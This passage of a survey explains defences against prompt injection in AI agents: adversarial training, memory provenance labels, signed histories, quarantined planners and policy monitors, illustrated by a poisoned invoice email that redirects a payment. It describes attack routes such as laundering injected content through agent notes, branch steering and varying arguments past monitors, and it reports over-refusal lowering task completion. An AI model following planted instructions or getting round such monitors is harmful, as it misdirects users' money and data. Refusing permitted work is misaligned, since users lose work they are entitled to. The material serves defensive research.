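To keep the model useful, Meta-SecAlign also stops it from moving too far from the original model's behaviour on the same injected text. But the original model obeys injections, so this holds the new model back. SecPO uses a different target, which is the original model's behaviour on the text before anyone added the injection:

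π_target(y | injected text) = π_original(y | clean text)

Here π is the probability that a model gives the answer y. The trainers can calculate the right-hand side because they added the injection themselves and still have the clean text. Training then minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

m = β log [π(y⁺ | injected) / π_original(y⁺ | clean)] − β log [π(y⁻ | injected) / π_original(y⁻ | clean)]

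The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. Meta-SecAlign uses the same formula, except that the original model also gets the injected text.

The other improvement is stronger practice attacks. For each training example, an automated search made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on a small model while that model was learning to resist. Chen and colleagues then used the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. These are its results on AgentDojo:

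| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks, up to 800 attempts | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 90.7% |

A fairly small open model can become about as resistant as GPT-5.5 without losing utility on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that models can't be relied on to be secure.

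Chen and colleagues do not think prompt injection is solved, though. Some resistance comes from refusing too much. On AgentDyn, a test in which the agent must change its plans based on what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Unnecessary refusals accounted for much of the shortfall. The researchers also expect future attacks to rely less on commands and more on false information, such as an invented bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software.

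### Why a low rate is not a bound

An attack success rate describes the attacks that somebody tried. A bound covers every text that an attacker could write. The difference matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a p = 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 55% after 800. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so the chance rises faster, but it levels off if some tasks resist every attempt.

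Against Meta-SecAlign, a fixed attack succeeded in 2.2% of cases, while a search with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 78.8%. The second test also used a better attack method and a smaller set of tasks, so the number of attempts doesn't account for the whole increase.

Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, that result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. It also doesn't measure resistance to kinds of attack that the tests did not include.

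Training makes attacks more expensive. Successful attacks on the SecPO model took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 on average, compared with 109 attempts and $5.92 for the original model. That would deter some attackers, but probably not one who hopes to redirect payment of a large invoice. A stranger who emails a company cannot watch its agent respond to hundreds of attempts, but may be able to test attacks on another copy of the same model and then send only one that worked.

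No wording in the email can change the decision of a policy that refuses untrusted account numbers, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. This holds only if the label, the policy and the code are all correct. Chen and colleagues point out that sandboxes, which use ordinary software to confine a program, have also failed in practice, although people believed they offered guarantees. They recommend combining resistant models with other layers of defence.

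Training cannot make up for a wrong label. SecPO teaches a model to follow instructions in trusted text and ignore those in text marked as untrusted, which assumes that the agent can tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues give an email from someone the user knows as an example of clearly trusted input. Jane's email would qualify, so a model that had learned its training perfectly would follow the attacker's instruction in it.

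## How can an agent's memory keep the origin of what it stores?

A model trained to distrust text marked as untrusted relies on that mark, which stored notes often lack. In several designs for agent memory, a program outside the model records where a note's content came from when the agent writes it. The model cannot edit this record, which determines what the note can later be used to justify. A note gains authority only through deliberate approval, not through being summarised, copied or repeated.

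### Binding a note to its origin

Louck built this idea into a system called TMA-NM. A memory from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Outside content cannot support any action, but the agent may still mention it along with its source.

The monitor takes the origin from the channel through which the content arrived, never from the wording. Three rules then close the three laundering routes:

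- A note that the agent writes after reading untrusted content is untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks.
- A tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs were, or if the tool is not on an approved list. The monitor does not need to know what happens inside the tool.
- Only independent trusted sources count as corroboration. They must have separate cryptographic identities and separate administrators, and must not draw on the same upstream data. Ten emails with the same account number count for nothing.

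Before a consequential action, the monitor picks out the value that matters, such as the account number v in a payment. It allows the action if at least one of these conditions holds:

U(v) = ∅, or |C(v)| ≥ 2, or the user has approved this exact action

Here U(v) is the set of retrieved untrusted memories that support v, and C(v) is the set of independent trusted sources that confirm it. The user's approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different payment.

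Louck tested the defence with these parts removed one at a time. Without the record of origins, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Attacks still failed without the route for corroborated values, but the agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

Louck's theorems concern one security property: a memory of untrusted origin cannot lead to a consequential action without enough independent confirmation or a fresh approval from the user.

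1. **Judging by content or derivation alone is unsound.** This is the earlier result about malleable defences. A program that explores every possible sequence of events found a forbidden action in three steps: store the text, paraphrase it, act on it. This assumes an attacker who can use the laundering routes.
2. **Binding at write time is necessary.** With the record of origins switched off, the forbidden action becomes reachable again. The result covers only the designs that Louck's formal model can express.
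3. **TMA-NM's rules are sufficient.** With origins fixed at writing and two confirmations required, the property holds in all 3,270 states that the model can reach. This also assumes that the confirming sources really are independent.

All three theorems assume that the monitor labels every write correctly and that the attacker cannot forge a label, break the cryptography or control the user's approvals. They also cover only a memory with three slots and at most two sessions. To go beyond those sizes, Louck had the program check that no single step can break the property from any state that satisfies it, then argued by hand that this carries over to any number of memories and sessions.

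In tests on eight language models, none of the 192 attempts for each laundering route succeeded, so the true success rate per route is below about 2% at the 95% confidence level. Louck also ran the monitor on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it, because the monitor kept the labels in its own record.

In another test, the attacker controlled trusted sources. One compromised source was not enough for an attack to succeed, but two independent ones let 67% of attacks through. Requiring three confirmations stopped those attacks. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream system, 67% of attacks also got through if the monitor only counted sources, but none did if it checked for the shared system.

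The weakest part is U(v), because the monitor has to work out which memories a value came from. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade. For example, if the model assembled an account number from fragments in several notes, the monitor might find no untrusted memory behind it and allow the payment. Louck leaves this problem to future work.

### The invoice across two sessions

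Under TMA-NM, the attack that worked through the agent's own summary would go like this:

1. In the first session, the worker asks for a summary of the week's email. The monitor labels the caterer's email untrusted because it came from outside.
2. The agent saves a note with the attacker's account number as the caterer's. The monitor records the note as untrusted because the agent had read that email.
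3. A month later, the worker asks the agent to pay the caterer's next invoice. The application retrieves the note, and the monitor still has its label.
4. The agent proposes a payment to the attacker's number. The monitor finds the untrusted note behind it and looks for two trusted confirmations. The vendor records hold a different number, so it finds none.
5. The monitor refuses the payment unless the worker approves that account and amount. If the agent proposes the number from the vendor records instead, no untrusted memory supports it and the payment goes through.

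The same rules add a step when the caterer really does change banks. Suppose the finance department has checked the new number and updated the vendor records. The agent's old note from the email also supports that number, so U(v) is not empty, and the vendor records are only one confirmation. The worker therefore has to approve the payment once. If the change were a fraud, the worker would catch it by phoning the caterer first, but would approve the attacker's account after checking the number against the email.

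Everything also depends on the first label. A monitor that trusted all mail from colleagues would trust the note based on Jane's email too.

### Support as trusted as the action is risky

TMA-NM requires two confirmations by default. Louck recommends requiring more for irreversible or far-reaching actions, such as large payments, and a fresh approval from the user for the riskiest ones. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* presents a memory firewall, PPMF, that ranks the sources themselves and sets the required rank by the type of action. The order is:

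unknown < outside content < trusted tool < user's history < confirmed by the user < system

A claim in memory can have no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources)

The authority a claim needs depends on the action it supports. Outside content is enough to support a search. Opening a saved workflow needs support from the user's history, and sending, deleting, buying, paying or changing a password needs something the user has confirmed. The note about the caterer could therefore help the agent find old invoices but could not justify a payment.

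PPMF finds the memories behind a call using the memory identifiers the call cites. If there are none, it matches account numbers, addresses and file names against its records. When the match is unclear, it applies the lowest trust level among all the candidates, so a confirmed note about one supplier cannot make another supplier's account trusted.

The paper compares PPMF with asking a model to guess a memory's origin from its wording. The test used 629 attacks and 97 legitimate actions based on AgentDojo runs, with 20 distracting memories added to each. The guessing model let 98.4% of attacks succeed when it judged leniently and blocked every legitimate action when it judged strictly. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed 99% of the legitimate actions.

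That zero follows largely from the set-up, since every legitimate risky action had a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The tests with damaged records are more informative:

| Damage to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of origins missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of outside content relabelled as the user's history | 0% | 100% |
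| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records created some work for the user but let no attack through. Relabelling outside content as history did not help the attacker, because these attacks needed a confirmation. Forged confirmations and lowered risk labels let attacks through at roughly the rate at which records were damaged.

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested a similar gate against an attacker who rewrote the text after each failure. After seven rounds, the model had proposed the attacker's action in 25 of 30 cases, and the gate had blocked it every time. Yin also points out that a confirmation record shows that somebody authorised an action, not that the action was right.

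### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can help protect origin records. A digital signature is a code computed from a text and a secret key. A valid signature proves that a holder of the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The text may still be false or harmful, and someone may have misled the signer.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested memory tagging in an agent that answers questions about company policy. The system uses a secret key held on the server to tag each memory. The tags cut the success rate of attackers who wrote false policies straight into the database from 93–100% to zero. But false policies that a legitimate user entered in the normal way got valid tags, and they still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

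SMSR limits the second kind of attack by voting. It draws five random samples from the retrieved memories, answers the question from each sample and takes the majority verdict. If one of 20 memories is false and each sample contains five, a given sample includes the false one with probability 1/4. The chance that at least three of the five samples include it is

10 (1/4)³ (3/4)² + 5 (1/4)⁴ (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

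In the test, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. With three false memories among the 20, the bound rises to 68.4%, so the method offers little protection against a persistent insider.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to everything the agent works with. Rajagopalan's employer, MACAW Security, develops the platform they use. Each prompt that the agent derives from the user's request carries a signed link to its parent and to the original. Its permissions can only shrink along the way. The agent's working state forms a hash chain, in which each entry depends on all earlier ones:

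Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature of the call ‖ result)

SHA256 computes a short fingerprint of its input, and ‖ joins pieces of text. If someone later inserts the line "The user is an administrator" into the history, the fingerprints no longer match.

The chain would not detect the false account number. The agent fetches the caterer's email through an authorised call to the mail tool, so the number enters the history with a valid signature and a correct fingerprint. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent and cannot ensure that the policies are correct. They report detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because they published only representative examples and left the full evaluation for later. Detecting reworded requests also relies on a language model to score how far a step has drifted from the user's request.

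### Tracing what a note came from

A signature on one of the agent's own notes shows that the agent wrote it, but not where the content came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a record of derivation. Every memory is signed and entered in a log from which nothing can be deleted unnoticed. When the agent writes a new memory, the system also estimates how strongly each retrieved memory influenced it, as a weight w between 0 and 1.

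MemLineage ranks memories from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new memory c takes the worst rank among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

rank(c) = max { rank(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Before a sensitive call, the monitor checks the ranks of the memories that the call relies on. It can then refuse the call, ask the user, or replace a bad value with one from a trusted source. In the caterer example, it could replace the attacker's account number with the one in the vendor records, if the policy names those records as an authority for account numbers.

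The advantage over TMA-NM's rule is precision. A note about the team's lunch preferences need not become untrusted just because the agent also had the caterer's email in view. The drawback is that the guarantee holds only while every link in the chain stays above the threshold. In one simulation, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of

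0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first four links and drops the fifth. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the new memory as trusted, so dropping a link can cause untrusted content to be labelled as trusted.

A second language model can estimate the weights, but it has to read the attacker's text. Ouyang and Hou pass it that text as quoted data and limit the length, but they acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the rule by making the model score every parent low. It is safer to give every retrieved memory full weight, which brings the system close to TMA-NM, or to treat memories with no clear parent as untrusted. Both settings mark more harmless notes as untrusted.

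A test of MemLineage used six banking cases from AgentDojo, with the agent set up to obey tool output readily. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. In the standard set-up, only one of the six had succeeded without a defence, so the result is evidence about MemLineage's gate rather than about how often such attacks work.

### Keeping untrusted memories out of the planner's sight

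*PerMIT* hides untrusted memories from the planner model, much as Willison's dual design hides emails, so it doesn't need to estimate their influence. A quarantined model searches the memory and returns only opaque names for what it finds. Before the planner can read one of these values or pass it to a sensitive tool, someone must approve it at a gate that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

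The paper proves two properties and checks their core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs:

- **Action integrity.** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user approved for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories. If the gate's displays and decisions D are the same in both, then so is the planner's behaviour B:

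D₁ = D₂ ⟹ B₁ = B₂

The proofs assume that labels follow the true source, that stored entries never change and that the gate displays values faithfully. Under those assumptions, untrusted memory can affect the planner only through what the gate shows and what the approver decides. In the paper, "trusted" refers to provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness.

An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool but not the purpose, and the agent can reuse it. If the worker has approved two suppliers' account numbers for payments, the theorem does not rule out the agent paying one supplier's invoice into the other's account. TMA-NM's single-use approvals are narrower. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, also tie each approval to one exact action. They point out that untrusted text can persist as a scheduled job, a saved skill or a changed file as well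 as a memory. Their code covers five of the ten points where their design needs a check, and they have not yet tested it against attacks.

A language model can replace the person at PerMIT's gate. No Trojan Hippo attack succeeded in tests with models as approvers. The design then relies again on a trusted model that reads the attacker's content, although the model judges one displayed value at a time.

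PerMIT can also pool approvals. Once enough users have approved an entry for a tool, others can use the entry without checking it themselves. According to the paper's proof, the risk of accepting poisoned entries falls as the community grows, provided that the number of identities an attacker can create is limited. Communities of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge this way, and none of the direct injections tested gained community approval.

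### What the protection costs

These designs all rely on approvals to let legitimate outside facts through. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the downside of this with six current models acting as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The user stated 20 details directly, such as a supplier's payout account. Another 15 legitimate details appeared only in outside documents, and attackers planted 30 items in other documents. Motwani repeated the test with five variations.

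The defence was Motwani's own version of the ideas in TMA-NM and similar designs. The system asked the user to confirm any untrusted value before an action used it, and untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions.

Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Showing the models each memory's label, without enforcing anything, reduced the rate to 0% or 1% for four models, but it was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Enforcement stopped every attack on five models. On Llama, 4.7% still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. This rose to 15.3% when the user approved half of them.

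The next table shows the cost with no attacker present, as shares of requests:

| Model | Completed without the user, no defence | Completed without the user, with the defence | Completed after a confirmation | Detail missing from memory | Agent had the detail but asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 86% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
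| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 86% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 86% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 86% | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 86% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

All six models reached 86% because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 outside details required one exchange with the user the first time an action needed it, so 15 of the 105 requests (14%) involved an exchange. The system then stored each detail as the user's own statement, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of different outside facts the agent relies on, not with the number of requests. The models differed only in whether they asked the user themselves or left the system to request confirmation.

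Almost no requests ended in a wrong action, but the simulated user always had the right answer. A real worker might not know the caterer's account number, or might copy it from the attacker's email.

With labels but no enforcement, the cautious models (Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku) completed only 70% to 75% of requests without asking the user, because the memory merged the user's answers with older untrusted notes on the same subject. The merged note became untrusted and later expired, so the model asked again. About half of Gemini's questions (80 of 155) concerned something the user had already told it. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones.

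Recording origins also made it possible to clean up memory after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents, every planted item disappeared from the labelled memories. In memories without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved remained. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate notes disappeared too.

The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence. This matters little for the enforced rules, which ignore wording, but a more persuasive attacker might get more approvals from a real person. The results may also overstate how much the defence hinders legitimate use, because Motwani's system marked everything the agent noted after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. Finer tracking, as in MemLineage, would mark fewer legitimate notes, but each missed link between a note and its source could let an attacker's note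 pass as trusted.

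## How can an agent be secured without trusting any language model?

Many of the defences described so far fail if an attacker's text misleads one particular language model. That model may screen incoming text, write the rules, or stand in for a person at an approval gate. A designer can avoid relying on any model by assuming that the attacker chooses every output of every model. Any guarantee that still holds under this assumption depends only on the reference monitor.

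### Moving the guarantee into the monitor

A policy that refuses untrusted account numbers already meets this standard, because it blocks payments to the attacker no matter how often the model proposes them.

A rule in the prompt does not secure an agent, because untrusted text in the same input can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that the check must run outside the model and cover every route to an action.

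*Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language and a monitor with proofs in Lean, and aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. *PerMIT* is the memory design that hides untrusted notes from the planner, and its theorems also hold if its models behave as adversaries. The paper describes those models as isolated from the attacker and "not assumed benign".

### Taking tools away

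A crude way to follow this rule is to remove dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) calls this a fence and analyses it for agents that follow a plan written in advance. It compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it reveals only what the reference agent could also reveal about the user's data. A calendar assistant may therefore share the user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, since that is its job. If a planted instruction makes it include a password reset code, that counts as a leak.

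Dongol proves that a plan leaks nothing extra if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the first untrusted read occurs. The proof covers a model that obeys any planted instruction, provided that each instruction produces a single call and the timing of the model's obedience does not depend on secrets. It assumes the planner is trustworthy, and it covers only leaks, not other harms such as a misdirected payment.

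An agent has to give up its ability to send messages before it first reads untrusted content. Suppose it reads an untrusted email, then a private account number, and only then gives up that ability. An instruction planted in the email can make the agent send the number before the ability is removed. Removing it between the two reads is also too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

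This does not help with the caterer's email, because the agent has to pay and reply after reading it. Dongol notes that the comparison does not measure the loss of tools, since the reference agent loses the same ones. A monitor that blocks every call would therefore count as perfectly secure.

### Three models with separate inputs

*Trident* describes a system of the same name that leaves the tools available and restricts what each model receives. It uses three language models:

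- The planner model chooses the actions. It reads the user's request, the tool definitions and the monitor's replies, but never raw untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools and starts each question with an empty context.
- The policy-writing model writes the rules for the task. It reads the user's request, the tool definitions and a set of rules that an administrator wrote beforehand.

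The first two roles come from Willison's pattern. The third model works much like the one in Conseca, and Trident isolates it even from the planner. The planner's requests depend on the information it has about the email, so if it could request new rules, an attacker could influence the model that writes them. When a proposed call matches no rule, the monitor therefore refuses it or refers it for approval, and never requests a new rule from the policy-writing model on its own initiative.

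The monitor checks every output from the three models before it takes effect. The trusted computing base consists of the monitor, the approval screen and the administrator's rules, and includes none of the models.

### Permissions in layers

The administrator's rules form the root policy, which applies to every task and which neither the user nor the agent can change. In *Trident*'s version of the caterer example, this policy lets the agent exchange mail within the company and with vendors on file, and pay up to $5,000 to any of three of those vendors.

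That is too broad for one task, so the policy-writing model narrows it based on the worker's request. It writes a task ceiling, which allows one payment, plus replies to Jane and one vendor contact. It also writes an initial policy, which only lets the agent read Jane's email and reply to her, so the agent cannot pay anyone yet.

The payment rule has to wait because nobody has yet read which vendor sent the invoice. Trident handles this with templates, which are rules with a gap in them:

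*Permit one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record on file.*

The administrator writes the templates. The policy-writing model can select a template and tighten it, for instance by lowering the cap if the worker mentioned a limit, but it cannot write a new template or loosen an existing one. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor copies the account number from the vendor record into θ without using any model. It also records the tool, record and field the number came from, so a trusted string from somewhere else cannot take its place. The rule allows only one successful payment.

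Before the task starts, a solver checks that the layers fit inside each other. As in Progent, A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows:

A(initial policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy)

The solver makes the same check for L(P), the set of allowed sequences of calls. Two payments of $4,000 each satisfy the cap when the monitor checks them separately, but a sequence with two payments breaks the ceiling. Finally, the solver checks that every template stays within the ceiling for every possible value of θ.

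These checks lead to Trident's first theorem. At every step,

calls allowed now ⊆ calls authorised so far ⊆ A(root policy)

and every call that runs has passed the root policy. The middle set grows only when the user confirms an amendment to the rules, and the amendment must also fit within the root policy.

A call that passes the root policy but not the task's own rules needs the user's approval. For example, the caterer may also ask for a small damage fee, which would be a second payment. The user sees the exact call with the label on each value, and approval permits that call once. Dongol shows that if approval covers a tool instead of an exact call, a planted instruction can use the permission that the user gave for a harmless reply to send private data.

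A payment to the account number in the email fails the root policy, so the monitor refuses it without asking the worker, who therefore can't approve it by mistake. However, the monitor automatically approves a call outside the task's rules if all the call's arguments are trusted. An attacker who steers the planner towards such a call could take the agent beyond those rules without the user seeing a request. The root policy still blocks any call that fails it, but a carelessly written one lets many calls through.

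### Sealed values and limited answers

Trident puts untrusted text in a store and gives the planner a handle, a name that hides both the contents and their length. The planner can pass a handle to a tool, so a drafted reply can become the body of an email without the planner reading it. Each value keeps its label as trusted or untrusted. The payment rule accepts an untrusted amount if it is under the cap, but requires a trusted account number.

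To choose the next action, the planner also has to learn something about the text. The monitor reveals an answer only if it comes from a finite list fixed before the question, and it charges for the answer in bits. These are the kinds of request the planner can make:

| What the planner requests | What it sees | Bits charged |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | The answer | 1 |
| One of k categories | The category | log₂ k |
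| One of n candidates, or none | The position in the list | log₂ (n + 1) |
| A count from 0 to N | The count | log₂ (N + 1) |
| A value extracted from the text | A handle | 0 |
| A new text based on the material | A handle | 0 |

An email address or account number does not come from a short list of possible answers, so it stays sealed.

FIDES also distinguishes answers by how much information they can carry, but when its planner reads an untrusted yes or no, the label of the whole conversation still rises. Trident's monitor instead adds one bit to a running total of how much untrusted data has reached the planner. The planner's later decisions inherit no label, which avoids label creep.

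The caterer's invoice would go like this:

1. The policy-writing model writes the task's rules, and the monitor checks them.
2. The planner requests Jane's email and gets a handle.
3. The planner sends the quarantined model a form with four questions. The answers about whether there is an invoice and which vendor sent it are visible. The amount and a drafted reply stay sealed.
4. The planner looks up the vendor, and the monitor fills the gap in the payment template.
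5. The planner proposes a payment to the account on file, with the sealed amount. The monitor checks the call against the root policy, the ceiling and the task's rules, then runs it.
6. The agent replies to the caterer and tells Jane.

Sealing continues after the task ends. If the agent makes a payment with an untrusted amount, the resulting bank balance becomes untrusted, because otherwise the planner could work out the amount from the balance. In later tasks, Trident treats everything the agent wrote earlier as untrusted. A note that lists the attacker's account number as the caterer's therefore comes back as a handle, however the agent worded it. The rule also restricts useful work, since a vendor record that the agent has updated cannot supply a trusted account number in a later task.

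### Two budgets and a bound

The administrator sets two budgets for each task, both in bits:

- The influence budget, β, limits the total charge for answers and other revealed information about untrusted data.
- The feedback budget, σ, limits what the planner learns from success and failure. The monitor charges one bit whenever hidden data could affect whether a query or a tool call succeeds.

In the invoice form, the yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit and the choice among three vendors costs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The total of 2.58 bits corresponds to

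2 × 3 = 2^2.58 = 6

possible answers. The attacker can influence which of the six the planner sees, but cannot add a seventh.

The monitor reserves each charge before it reads the hidden data, and the charge does not depend on the result. If too little of the budget remains, the monitor returns a fixed notice and reveals nothing. With β = 3, the planner has 0.42 bits left after the form, so it cannot ask another yes-or-no question.

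*Trident*'s second theorem concerns the observable trace of a run. The trace contains the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies, the calls that ran and how the run ended, but not the contents of handles. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same, everything an attacker could write leads to at most

⌊2^(β+σ)⌋

different traces.

The proof first shows that the charged replies determine the trace. Two runs start with the same information, so the planner makes the same first proposal in both. The runs can differ only after a charged reply differs. The possible replies therefore form a tree, and each complete run ends at a leaf. A reply that costs c bits has at most 2^c possible values. If r bits remain before it, r − c remain afterwards, so the number of leaves below that point is at most

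2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r

At the start r = β + σ, which gives the theorem.

With β = 3 and σ = 2, the bound is 2⁵ = 32 traces. Only 10 are possible if the agent sends the invoice form and then proposes the payment. There is one trace in which the form fails, and there are three in which it reports no invoice and names one of three vendors. The other six are those in which the form reports an invoice from one of the three vendors and the payment then either runs or fails.

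With both budgets at zero, only one trace is possible, so the attacker has no influence over which calls run. But the planner also gets no information from the email, so it could not deal with the caterer's requests.

The idea of measuring untrusted influence in bits is older than these agents. In 2010, Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, defined contamination as the amount of information that a program's trusted outputs carry about its untrusted inputs. They calculated the average as

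C = I(U_in, T_out | T_in)

where I is mutual information, U_in is the untrusted input, and T_in and T_out are the trusted input and output. This average depends on how likely each input is. If almost every email contains an invoice, a yes carries much less than one bit on average. Trident charges the full bit anyway, because an attacker can pick the unlikely answer.

### What the bound is worth in a real run

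*Trident* tests the system on ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, most of which resemble the caterer's in that untrusted content determines part of the plan. In the median run, the monitor charged 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Adding the low figures and the high figures gives

2²⁴ ≈ 17 million and 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

possible traces. Nobody could check that many for harmful ones, so at this size the number offers little assurance.

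The bound also doesn't cover the contents of the handles. The attacker can choose any invoice amount up to $5,000, or any wording for the drafted reply, within a single trace, so 32 traces can allow far more than 32 outcomes.

The budgets did not affect the test results, because the researchers set them too high to run out. They attribute the security they measured to the sealed handles, the policy and the user's review. They also replayed the recorded runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, which still allows up to 2⁶⁴ traces. With GPT-4.1, the cap would have stopped about a quarter of the few attacks that succeeded when the user approved everything, but it would also have lowered the task completion rate by about five percentage points.

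A value that adds more bits to the monitor's count is not necessarily more dangerous. In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay for the cheapest one that could arrive in time. An attacker had added a false account number to one offer. The monitor counted 10.8 bits of influence and 4 bits of feedback, enough for about 28,500 traces. The largest item, at 6 bits, was the number of records in the payment tool's reply, which made no difference to the task. The answer about whether a supplier could meet the deadline added only one bit, but it decided who was paid. The false account number had no effect because the planner took the account from the user's payment history.

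Clarkson and Schneider's definition has the same limitation, since it measures how much untrusted information is present, not how it is used. Foerster and colleagues identified branch steering, an attack in which a single false observation can send an agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 such attacks on CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of the 74 attacks, 65 (87.8%) succeeded, even though the attacker could not add a step to the plan.

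Their own system, COBRA, limits the damage by restricting each branch before the agent sees any web page. For web requests, COBRA always restricts which sites the branch may contact. It also restricts which operations the branch may perform on a site and which values it may send, but only if the user has approved a description of that site's operations. Ordinary programs check outgoing requests against these restrictions. In the main tests, none of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's completed tasks when there was no attack. In a separate test without approved descriptions, all 14 attacks that used an unauthorised operation on a permitted site succeeded. COBRA blocked all 14 once it had the descriptions. However, COBRA still depends on a language model to write the restrictions. In a hand check of 30 cases, the model got 28 right, made one too strict and made one loose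 enough to allow an unauthorised action.

For the caterer's invoice, the policy therefore gives a more useful limit than the count of traces. If the planner stays within the task's rules, the worst possible payment is $5,000 to the wrong vendor on file, whether the attacker controls one bit or 26. With 26 bits, an attacker could almost spell out an eight-digit account number through a series of yes-or-no answers, but the payment template would still reject the number because it did not come from a vendor record.

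The sealed handles take away the attacker's chance to persuade the planner, an effect that neither a cap nor a count captures. Undefended agents on ReplanInject read a median of 376 to 400 characters of each 428-character injection. No Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and the longer of these pieces also occurred in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

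### A model that always obeys the attacker

Trident's tests used ordinary models, which sometimes resist an injection and so help the defence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) instead simulates a model that obeys every planted instruction, tries every attack in a library with every available variation, and floods the human reviewer with requests.

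The simulated agent has 13 tasks and 12 tools, which range from reading email to changing industrial equipment settings. A separate program compares each completed action with what the user's request authorises. It also rates the severity of unauthorised actions, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared defences that try to influence the model with four monitors of increasing strictness. The weakest monitor only has a list of permitted tools. Two others also check the arguments of each call, one naively and one with protection against tricks such as an extra address hidden in a list of recipients. The strictest grants only the permissions that the task needs and controls where confidential data may go. These are the results against the model that always obeys, where a severe action has a rating of at least 8:

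| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a severe action | Average severity of the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked untrusted text and a detector model | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Naive argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions for the exact task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
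| The same, with marked text and a detector | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| The same permissions, with human review after untrusted reads | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Human review after untrusted reads, without a monitor | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

The naive checks did no better than the plain list because the attacker kept varying the arguments until one version got through. A deterministic monitor can therefore still let attacks through. Of 33 effective variations, the naive checks alone would have admitted 18, the hardened checks 6 and the strictest monitor 1.

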